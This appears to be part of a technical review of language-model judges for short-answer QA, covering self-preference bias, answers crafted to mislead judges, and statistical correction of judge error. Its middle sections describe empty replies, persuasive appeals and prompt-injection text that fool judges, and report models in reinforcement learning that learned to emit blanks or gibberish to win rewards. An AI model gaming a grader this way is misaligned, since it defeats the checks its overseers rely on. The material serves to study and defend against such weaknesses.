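Ho and colleagues ran the main test on extractive answers. Seven judges graded answers from four QA models, all of which were also judges. The researchers counted self-preference when a model accepted its own answer and all six other judges rejected it. They also tried looser rules that let one or two of the other judges agree with the model.

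The table gives these cases as a share of the answers that failed exact match (EM). The last column shows how often a newer model from the same family (Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B) was the only judge to accept the answer.

| QA model | Only the model itself accepts | Up to one other judge agrees | Up to two others agree | Only the newer relative accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.77% | 12.04% | 14.77% | 0.60% |
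| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.26% | 0.77% | 1.62% | 0.85% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.63% | 2.06% | 4.48% | 0.03% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.14% | 0.34% | 0.85% | 0.03% |

Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no self-preference bias, apart from a relatively small one in Llama 3.1 8B. They attribute this to the judge seeing the reference answer, which leaves little room for favouritism. This is plausible, but the test lacks a control, namely how often the same judge is alone in accepting other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B is alone in accepting 5.8% of its own answers. The same rate for other models' answers would mean that it is a weak judge rather than a biased one, while a rate of 1% would mean that it strongly favours itself.

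The published examples look more like weak judging than a preference for the model's own answers. Asked for Abigail's nickname, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Abigail", then accepted this answer although the reference was "Abby". It also accepted its own "Ralph Vaughan Williams" when the reference was "Ravel". A competent judge would reject both answers regardless of who wrote them.

Measuring these rates as a share of all EM failures also exaggerates the differences between models, because many answers that fail EM are correct. On Quoref and DROP, Qwen 2.5 72B judged about 59% of Llama 3.1 8B's EM failures to be wrong, compared with 26% of Llama 3.1 70B's. If the other two datasets are similar, the 8B model was alone in accepting roughly 10% of its own wrong answers, and the 70B model roughly 1%. That difference is still large, but the ratio is about 10 to 1, rather than the 22 to 1 between 5.77%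 and 0.26%.

The low rates for the other three models don't rule out a small bias either. A rate of 0.63% could still be several times the rate for other models' answers. The unanimity rule may also hide some cases, because two of the six other judges always come from the QA model's own family. If they share its bias, they accept the answer too, and the case doesn't count.

### Comparing with other models' wrong answers

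In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control for pairwise grading. They looked only at questions that the judge had got wrong and an opponent had answered correctly, or at least better.

1. The judge compares its own wrong answer with the opponent's right one. The researchers record the probability that it votes for its own, p(own).
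2. They replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The opponent's answer stays the same, and they record the probability that the judge votes for the replacement, p(other).
3. They subtract one from the other and average over the questions:

self-preference = average of [p(own) − p(other)]

Suppose there are three such questions.

| Question | p(own) | p(other) | Difference |
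|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The judge gives 60% of the vote to its own wrong answers, but it also gives 50% to other models' wrong answers, so only 10 points are self-preference. Without this control, the judge would seem to have a serious bias towards its own answers.

The researchers applied this method to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the findings lost statistical significance. The average includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge favours other models' wrong answers over its own. Capping these at 100% would lower the average only to about 85%.

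The table shows some of the results. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about long passages.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
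| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 | news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the outlier in Ho and colleagues' test, shows no self-preference on either task here. This supports the view that it is a weak judge, although choosing between two answers differs from checking one against a reference. GPT-4's apparent self-preference on summaries also disappears, but that result is based on 59 summaries and uses GPT-5 to determine which summary was better.

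The bias that remains in the larger models is substantial, but it could come from repeated mistakes rather than self-preference. A judge that wrongly answered "B" may vote for "B" again because it still calculates that "B" is right, while another model's wrong answer may be "C". To test this, the researchers used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones, so some self-preference seems to be real, at least in pairwise grading.

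### Studies that report a bias

#### Strong models and their own mistakes

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran one of the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, they used mathematics, coding and knowledge questions with checkable answers. When Qwen 2.5 72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. But in mathematics pairs with exactly one right answer, when it voted for itself, its answer was the right one about 97% of the time.

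These figures are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. If its answer is correct in 95 of 100 pairs, and it votes for all of those and for 4 of its 5 wrong answers, then 96% of its votes for itself (95 of 99) are correct, even though it also votes for 80% of its wrong answers.

The same study found that writing out reasoning before the verdict reduced these mistakes. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, their results were mixed, and reasoning increased self-preference in some Qwen judges.

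#### Small models that guess

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found more bias in small models. They measured bias as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate three other language models gave those answers. The difference was 41.7 points for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen 2.5 14B.

This measure counts guessing as self-preference. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answers half the time, however bad they are, so a tiny model facing a much better opponent will seem very biased. This appears to have happened in Roytburg and colleagues' study, where the 0.5-billion-parameter model gave 49.8% of the vote to its own inferior answers and 50.0% to other models'.

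A second experiment in *Beyond the Surface* points to writing style as one cause. When another model rewrote both answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

#### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers that two other judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted how often the model chose a designated answer when comparing answers from two other models.

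Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229.

The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for style or length, although the researchers say it does. Each of the two other models is used in turn as the designated one, so any preference for one of them cancels out in the baseline. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still seem to favour itself. Similarly, a negative score could come from a judge that writes short answers but prefers longer ones.

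#### Scores for one answer at a time

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, studied judges that score one answer at a time. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three people rated each answer on the same scales. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = a + b × human score + g (if the answer is the judge's own) + f (if it comes from a relative)

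Here g measures self-preference and f measures favouritism towards models from the same family. For example, if a = 0, b = 0.8 and g = 0.25, the judge gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer that people rated 0.5, and 0.65 to its own answer with the same human rating.

The real effects were far smaller, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so even a difference of 0.02 could change a ranking.

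The human ratings were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. Such noise makes b too small, so some of the real quality of a strong judge's answers can end up in g. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also showed more bias than usual on logical correctness, which includes factual accuracy. A judge without a reference may miss its own factual errors, which would appear as self-preference in the regression.

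#### Yes/no verdicts on objective criteria

The closest evidence to short-answer grading, apart from Ho and colleagues' own test, comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve judges decided whether an output met a requirement that a program could also check. On IFEval the requirements were instructions such as "no commas", and on LiveCodeBench they were tests that a piece of code had to pass. The measure of bias is a ratio:

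ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were significantly above it. Qwen 3 235B had a ratio of 1.30, so if it passed 10% of unrelated models' failed answers, it would pass 13% of its own. On LiveCodeBench, most judges had a significant bias, and GPT-5's ratio was 20.

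GPT-5's ratio is high, but its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were 97% accurate overall. A ratio can be large even when both error rates are small: passing 2% of its own incorrect solutions and 0.1% of other models' would also give 20. GPT-5 probably also fails mostly on hard problems, where its verdicts are least reliable. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty, but this ratio does not control for it.

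Self-preference can change scores considerably when the criteria are subjective. On HealthBench, a test of medical chat, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did.

### Models of the same family

A judge may also favour answers from other models in its family. These models could have similar training data and make similar mistakes. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this bias in the GPT and Claude families but not in Llama or Mistral. Pombal and colleagues found similar ratios for outputs from a judge's family and for the judge's own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked answers from their own family higher than outside judges did, by about as much as they overranked their own answers.

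The medical study also found slightly less bias when the judges could see the authors' names than when the names were hidden, so anonymous grading is not a sufficient safeguard. The bias may come from a shared style or shared errors, since a judge can prefer answers like its own without knowing who wrote them.

Ho and colleagues found little favouritism between related models and conclude that it is weaker than self-preference. Their figures show the opposite for Llama 3.1 70B. Of its answers, 0.85% were accepted only by Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.26% only by Llama 3.1 70B itself. Llama 3.3 may be more lenient in general, because it also gave every QA model in the study higher scores than Qwen 2.5 did.

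Those scores allow a rough check. The table shows how many more points the Llama and Mistral judges gave each family's answers than the Qwen judge did, averaged over the four datasets and each family's two QA models.

| Family of the QA models | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Mistral 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | +3.8 | +7.5 |
| Qwen | +4.5 | +9.3 |
| Gemma | +4.9 | +6.8 |
| Mistral | +9.4 | +9.6 |

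The Llama judge gave Llama models the fewest extra points, the opposite of what we would expect if it favoured its own family. The Mistral judge gave Mistral models the most, but only 0.3 points more than it gave Qwen models. The QA models' accuracy also affects these figures, because weaker models give a lenient judge more wrong answers to accept. A bias of a point or two could therefore go unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

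Using a judge from a different model family than any of the QA models avoids most self-preference. When that isn't possible, a panel of judges from several families helps. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

### Which results apply to grading against a reference

Most of the evidence comes from judges that had no reference answer, and much of it from pairwise grading.

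| Study | What the judge does | Reference shown? | Control for wrong answers the judge can't recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | mostly picks one of two | no | none |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | picks one of two | no | none |
| *Beyond the Surface* | picks one of two | no | none |
| Roytburg and colleagues | picks one of two | no | other models' wrong answers to the same question |
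| Yang and colleagues | picks one of two | no | only pairs of similar quality |
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | ranks several answers | no | outside judges' rankings of the same answer |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | scores one answer | no | human scores |
| Pombal and colleagues | mainly passes or fails one output | no, but a stated criterion | unrelated models' failures |
| Ho and colleagues | passes or fails one answer | yes | none |

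Pairwise results probably overstate self-preference for short answers, because a judge that has to pick between two equally correct answers may choose the one whose style is more familiar. Pombal and colleagues compared grading formats directly on IFEval and found significantly more self-preference in pairwise grading.

The reference should reduce the bias further, because the judge no longer has to work out the right answer. The exception is a judge that overrules references, as GPT-4o often did in the tests with swapped answers. A wrong answer that a model gave from memory will often match its parametric knowledge, so such a model may accept that answer when it acts as the judge. It might accept the same answer from any model, but this would raise its own score most because it makes that mistake most often. The risk is smaller in extractive question answering, since the answer should come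 from the passage.

There is little recent evidence on judges that are given reference answers. As noted earlier, GPT-5.6-Sol graded its own answers only slightly more leniently than other models' answers.

A researcher can adapt Roytburg and colleagues' control to single-answer grading by taking questions that both the judge and another QA model answered wrongly:

self-preference = lenient error on the judge's own answers − lenient error on the other model's answers

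Suppose that on 200 such questions, the judge accepts 12 of its own wrong answers and 8 of the other model's. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the sample is too small to tell whether the bias is real. If 20% of the judge's answers are wrong, a bias of that size would raise its benchmark score by only 0.4 points.

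## How answers can be written to mislead a judge

String matching only compares the candidate answer with the reference. A language model judge reads the candidate in the same prompt as the grading instructions, and any word in that prompt can affect the verdict. Many prompts, including the one in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, put markers around the candidate, but the text between them can still affect the verdict.

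A candidate can mislead a judge in several ways:

- An empty answer, such as a lone punctuation mark or a phrase that announces a solution without giving one, may pass by accident.
- Persuasive wording surrounds a wrong answer with claims in its favour, for example that an expert has checked it.
- Steering text addresses the judge and tries to dictate the verdict.

Empty answers need no bad intent. A QA model can produce one when its output breaks off early.

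### Empty answers

The trivia study *Judging the Judges* also tested judges on four fixed kinds of reply. One copied a reference answer word for word, so it was always right. The other three were always wrong. Two were single words of agreement, and one repeated the question. Judges mostly rejected the repeated question, but some accepted the single words, and Llama 2 70B did so often. Some judges also rejected exact copies of the reference answer.

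The researchers suspect that the judge may mistakenly grade a reference answer instead of the reply when the reply has nothing to do with the question. General leniency could also explain part of the result, since Llama 2 70B accepted about a third of ordinary wrong answers.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, using ten replies that contained no answer: a blank space, three punctuation marks and six short phrases that introduce a solution. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and one of these replies, and had to write "yes" or "no". The standard prompt told it to write "no" if the solution was unclear or incomplete.

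Three of the five datasets were mathematical. Multi-subject RLVR is the closest to short-answer grading, and its 6,000 questions include factual and common-sense ones. The table shows how often nine of the judges accepted the empty replies, and how well they agreed with people on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Multi-subject, average | Multi-subject, worst reply | All five datasets, average | Kappa with people |
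|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% | 80.6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% | 12.4% | not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.90 |

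Researchers trained the last three models specifically to grade answers. Among the others, even judges that agreed well with people could still be misled. Qwen 2.5 72B was the best judge in Ho and colleagues' study, and Llama 3 70B was among the best in the trivia study, yet both accepted most of the empty replies. Ordinary validation samples contain few empty answers, so they don't reveal this weakness. Larger size didn't help Qwen 2.5 either, as the 72B version accepted empty replies about five times as often as the 7B version.

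The newest general-purpose judge in this test, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

#### The prompt matters too

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested 13 kinds of manipulated answer on 471 mathematics questions. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted only 0.4% of the empty symbols, whereas Zhao and colleagues' version of the same judge accepted between 70% and 87% of the empty symbols in their tests on the MATH dataset.

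The prompt is a likely reason. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out, Qwen 2.5 72B's average acceptance rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 51.4% to 4.9% on Multi-subject RLVR. (On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.)

Their standard prompt also puts the candidate answer directly before the reference answer. When the candidate is a phrase that introduces a solution, the right answer comes immediately after it, and the judge may read the two as a single response. Most short-answer prompts put the reference first, which may be safer.

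### Confident, doubtful and persuasive wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports the test closest to extractive grading; the only difference is that the test includes no passage. It uses 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Bing Chat from EVOUNA, the human-labelled set of trivia and search questions. GPT-4o added an expression of confidence or doubt to each answer, and people checked the results. Five judges then graded every version against the reference answers.

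The table shows how many of GPT-4's correct answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Plain | Confident | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

No judge accepted correct answers more often when they sounded confident. Confident wording mostly didn't help wrong answers either. Llama 3 8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were worded plainly but only 38% when they were worded confidently. The main problem is that some judges reject correct answers that express doubt. If a QA model hedged on a fifth of its correct answers and GPT-4o graded them as it did in this test, the share of all the model's correct answers that GPT-4o accepts would fall by 3.8 percentage points.

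Some of these rejections are defensible, because the added expressions included "I don't know" and "seems unlikely", which can turn an answer into a refusal or a denial. But the expressions hardly affected human graders, whose accuracy on samples of 100 answers was 87.3% for the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the doubtful one. Warning the judge about such expressions, or asking it to reason first, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

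Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, studied how persuasive language affects judges. GPT-4o wrote deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics datasets. The researchers then added one of seven kinds of appeal, such as flattery, pity or a claim of expert approval, and 14 judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

The largest average increase was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, for GPT-3.5 on one dataset. GPT-4o, the most robust judge, gave scores up to 4.2% higher. The most effective appeal referred to the judge's supposed earlier verdicts. It raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, by an average of 3.55% in those 22, while appeals to pity raised them in only 7. Instructions designed to counter persuasion helped only partly.

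This task differs greatly from judging short extractive answers, because the judges had no reference answer and could give partial credit for long solutions. Even without persuasion, Qwen 2.5 72B scored the wrong solutions at 2.6 to 3.6 points on average, depending on the dataset. An increase of 0.1 or 0.2 on that scale need not change any verdict from "incorrect" to "correct". A judge given the reference "1909" should also be much less susceptible to praise for the answer "1912".

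### Text written to steer the verdict

One of Huang and colleagues' 13 categories was prompt injection, meaning text meant to override the judge's instructions. It succeeded in 0.2% of cases with Qwen 2.5 7B and never with Qwen 2.5 72B. It succeeded much more often with the versions of these models specialised for mathematics, in 35.2% and 8.3% of cases respectively.

Qwen 2.5 72B accepted at most 1.3% of manipulated answers in any of the six main categories. This result doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that all judges that generate text are highly vulnerable to such answers.

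These were simple, fixed texts, and a determined attacker can do better. Raina and colleagues (2024) and Jiawen Shi and colleagues (2024) both showed that purpose-built text can change judges' verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of judges and other automatic checkers. In one of those studies, a deliberate search found replies that fooled the judge more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which Gupta and Joshi treat as an upper bound. More realistic additions worked 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges based on Llama, and at most 23% of the time on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

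### When the verdict is a training reward

A judge's weakness affects a QA model's reported score only as often as the model's outputs happen to trigger it. If 2% of the outputs are blank and the judge accepts half of them, the score rises by one percentage point.

The risk is greater when developers use the verdicts to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, the judge gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

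advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the judge rejects seven wrong ones but accepts a blank. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the blank has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards blanks. If all eight answers are eventually blank and the judge accepts them all, every advantage is 0, so nothing pushes the model back towards writing answers.

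Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem in a similar way, while training a model with Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge. The trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and according to Gupta and Joshi, about 94% of them had become the same empty phrase.

A judge that agrees better with human graders on ordinary answers may still be misled. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge, which raised the share of correct answers it marked as correct from 49% to 62% among those a rule-based checker had not accepted. They then used its grades as rewards to train a model. After about 450 training steps, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the same model fell. The model had learned to get high rewards by writing single symbols or long stretches of gibberish.

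Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Models in training don't always find a judge's weaknesses. Before fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues' small judge accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols given as answers in a direct test, but the model in training never exploited this. The researchers suspect that the model wasn't capable enough. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model.

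### Defences

#### Exact match, extraction and length limits

Running exact match first does not stop false acceptances, because an empty answer that fails the match still goes to the judge, which can accept it. In Huang and colleagues' training run, a rule-based check came before the judge, and the model still learned to exploit the judge.

Extracting the short answer before grading should help more. If the QA model puts its answer between tags, a program can discard everything outside them, including hedges and appeals to the judge. The program can also mark a response wrong if the tags contain no letter or digit.

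A program should extract the final answer, because a judge can fail to do so. Omni-Judge, a model trained to grade mathematics, has to extract the final answer before comparing it with the reference, yet it accepted 14.3% of Zhao and colleagues' empty replies.

Limiting the length of the extracted answer would leave little room for persuasion, but it would not catch a two-word empty phrase and might reject long correct answers. The studies above did not measure the effect of program-based extraction or length limits separately, so the case for these defences is inferred from how judges fail.

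#### Training the judge on empty answers

Zhao and colleagues trained their Master-RM judges on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 empty ones. To make the empty ones, they had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it "no". None of the ten test replies was in the training data.

The 7B judge then accepted 0.1% of empty replies on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and the 32B judge accepted 0.8% and 5.4%. But most of the improvement seems to come from training on ordinary graded answers. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model as Master-RM 7B and was trained only on the 160,000 graded answers, accepted 1.1% on average, compared with 12.6% for the original model. The extra examples mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

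The researchers did not test these judges as a source of training rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that did, using a similar defence. In that study, training the judge on replies known to fool it cut the average number of false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. But a new search still found replies that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

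Huang and colleagues recommend xVerify, a judge trained to give a verdict without written reasoning. Its 3B version accepted at most 1.1% of manipulated answers in the six main categories, and a model trained with it did not learn to exploit it. The researchers think this is partly because there is no reasoning for an answer to influence. The specialised training probably matters more, because Zhao and colleagues' judges also gave one-word verdicts and many failed badly.

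#### Reasoning, voting and a second judge

Asking one judge to reason and taking the majority of five verdicts does not reliably reduce its acceptance of empty replies. In Zhao and colleagues' test, this method lowered Qwen 2.5 72B's average acceptance rate for such replies from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen 2.5 7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

If two judges must both accept an answer, the rate of false acceptance can't exceed the lower of their individual rates. On Multi-subject RLVR, Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o together would accept at most 10.4% of the empty replies, compared with 51.4% for Qwen alone. However, strict error rises because either judge can reject a correct answer.

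A majority vote gives no such guarantee, because judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges were worth only about two independent votes.

#### Testing a judge before use

Leaving out the question also reduces false acceptances, but without it a judge can't grade some short answers, such as "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers".

Researchers can test a judge's prompt without human labels by submitting empty answers to a few hundred questions. If the judge accepts none of 300, its true acceptance rate for that kind of answer is probably below 1%. During training, people should also grade a sample of the latest answers from the model being trained.

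## How judge errors change a benchmark score, and how to correct it

A benchmark score is the share of answers that the judge accepts. The judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. Anyone who knows how often it makes each mistake can calculate the true accuracy from the score.

### From the observed score to the true accuracy

Let p be the QA model's true accuracy, s the judge's strict error and l its lenient error. The judge accepts a share 1 − s of the correct answers and a share l of the wrong ones, so

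observed score = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)l

The binary judge in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* had a strict error of 0.198 and a lenient error of 0.027 against fact-checked labels. If a QA model is right 70% of the time, this judge reports

0.70 × 0.802 + 0.30 × 0.027 = 0.5695

or about 57%. (As explained earlier, the strict error would probably be lower on an ordinary dataset.)

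Collecting the terms in p gives

observed score = l + (1 − s − l)p

The factor in front of p is Youden's J, here 0.775, and the measured difference between two QA models is their true difference multiplied by J. Models with true accuracies of 70% and 60% score 57.0% and 49.2%, so a gap of 10 points becomes 7.75. The ranking is still correct, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

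A judge with the same error rates on two models can overrate one and underrate the other. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when a model's true accuracy p equals l/(s + l), where l is the judge's lenient error and s is its strict error. For the binary judge this is 12%, so it underrates nearly every QA model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a lenient error of 0.3 and a strict error of 0.1, which overrates models that are less than 75% accurate and underrates those that are more accurate.

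Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (observed score − l) / (1 − s − l)

For the binary judge, (0.5695 − 0.027)/0.775 recovers 0.70. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires J > 0, meaning the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### When one pair of error rates is not enough

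Correcting every QA model's score with the same measured values of s and l cannot change the order of the models, because the correction subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same J. If the raw ranking is wrong, the corrected ranking is also wrong, and the gaps between the models' scores are larger.

Suppose model A is slightly better than model B but puts its answers in long sentences, so the judge rejects more of A's correct answers than B's.

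| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Strict error | 15% | 5% |
| Lenient error | 5% | 5% |
| Observed score | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| Corrected with the average rates (10% and 5%) | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 80.0% | 76.0% |

The judge puts B ahead by 4.4 points. The shared correction increases this to 5.2 points, and only separate rates restore the true order.

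Differences like this are likely in practice. Judges seldom reject an answer that matches the reference exactly, so they have fewer chances to make strict errors on a QA model that often produces exact matches.

Ho and colleagues' results also suggest that error rates vary. The correlation between their best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, and the human labels ranged from 0.723 on Mixtral's answers to 0.945 on Llama 3.1 8B's. If 70% to 80% of the answers were correct, these correlations correspond to roughly 14 to 19 disagreements out of 161 for Mixtral and 3 or 4 for Llama. A correlation also depends on the share of correct answers, but among models of ordinary accuracy that effect is far too small to explain the gap. The correlations don't show which kind of mistake the judge made, so the rate of each kind can't be calculated from them.

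In the same study, two judges ranked the same pair of models in opposite orders on Quoref. The Llama 3.3 70B judge scored Mistral 7B at 80.5% and Qwen 2 7B at 64.2%, while the Qwen judge scored Mistral 7B at 57.9% and Qwen 2 7B at 61.1%. If each judge had made mistakes at the same rates on both models, the judges would have agreed on the order, apart from chance, so at least one judge's error rates must have differed between the models.

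#### A case where the correction made things worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested corrections on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose answers are known. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing.

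| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse. It divided the raw gap of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38, which gives about −33, and its interval excludes the true gap by a wide margin. Using separate rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to use. The last method, explained below, got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size.

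These judges were much weaker than a good short-answer judge that has the reference answer, so errors this large should be rare in extractive question answering. Fiedler's mathematics test is closer to a normal case. Mistral Large's J was 0.40 on one model's answers and 0.52 on the other's, and the interval for the difference included zero, so using the same error rates for both models looked acceptable. The two models were practically tied, but the correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

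Fiedler therefore treats a similar J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing rates. The check is also rather imprecise. With 200 labelled answers per model and error rates like the binary judge's, J has a margin of error of about 8 points for each model and 11 for the difference. It could therefore miss a 10-point difference in strict error, which was enough to reverse the ranking in the worked example above.

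### What a small labelled sample provides

The error rates come from a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. Because the sample is small, the rates are uncertain, and the corrected score inherits that uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give its variance as

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × l(1 − l)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

where o is the observed score, n is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labelled sample. The 95% interval is the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (The published interval also makes small adjustments for small samples.)

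The three terms in the numerator come from the limited number of judged answers, the uncertainty in the lenient error and the uncertainty in the strict error. Running the judge on more answers reduces only the first. Dividing by J² increases the variance when the judge is poor, and halving J quadruples it if the numerator stays the same.

Without a correction, a large test can produce a narrow interval around a wrong score. If the binary judge grades 10,000 answers from the 70% model, the usual interval around the raw score is about 57% ± 1. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate.

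#### Prediction-powered inference

A second method skips the error rates. Prediction-powered inference measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled sample and subtracts the difference from the judge's score on the remaining answers:

corrected score = judge's score on the unlabelled answers − (judge's score on the labelled sample − human score on the labelled sample)

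Suppose the judge accepts 57% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, it accepts 55% and people accept 69%. The judge's rate is 14 points too low on the labelled sample, so the corrected score is 57 + 14 = 71%.

A tuned version, known as PPI++, gives the judge less weight when it is less reliable:

corrected score = human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the unlabelled answers − judge's score on the sample)

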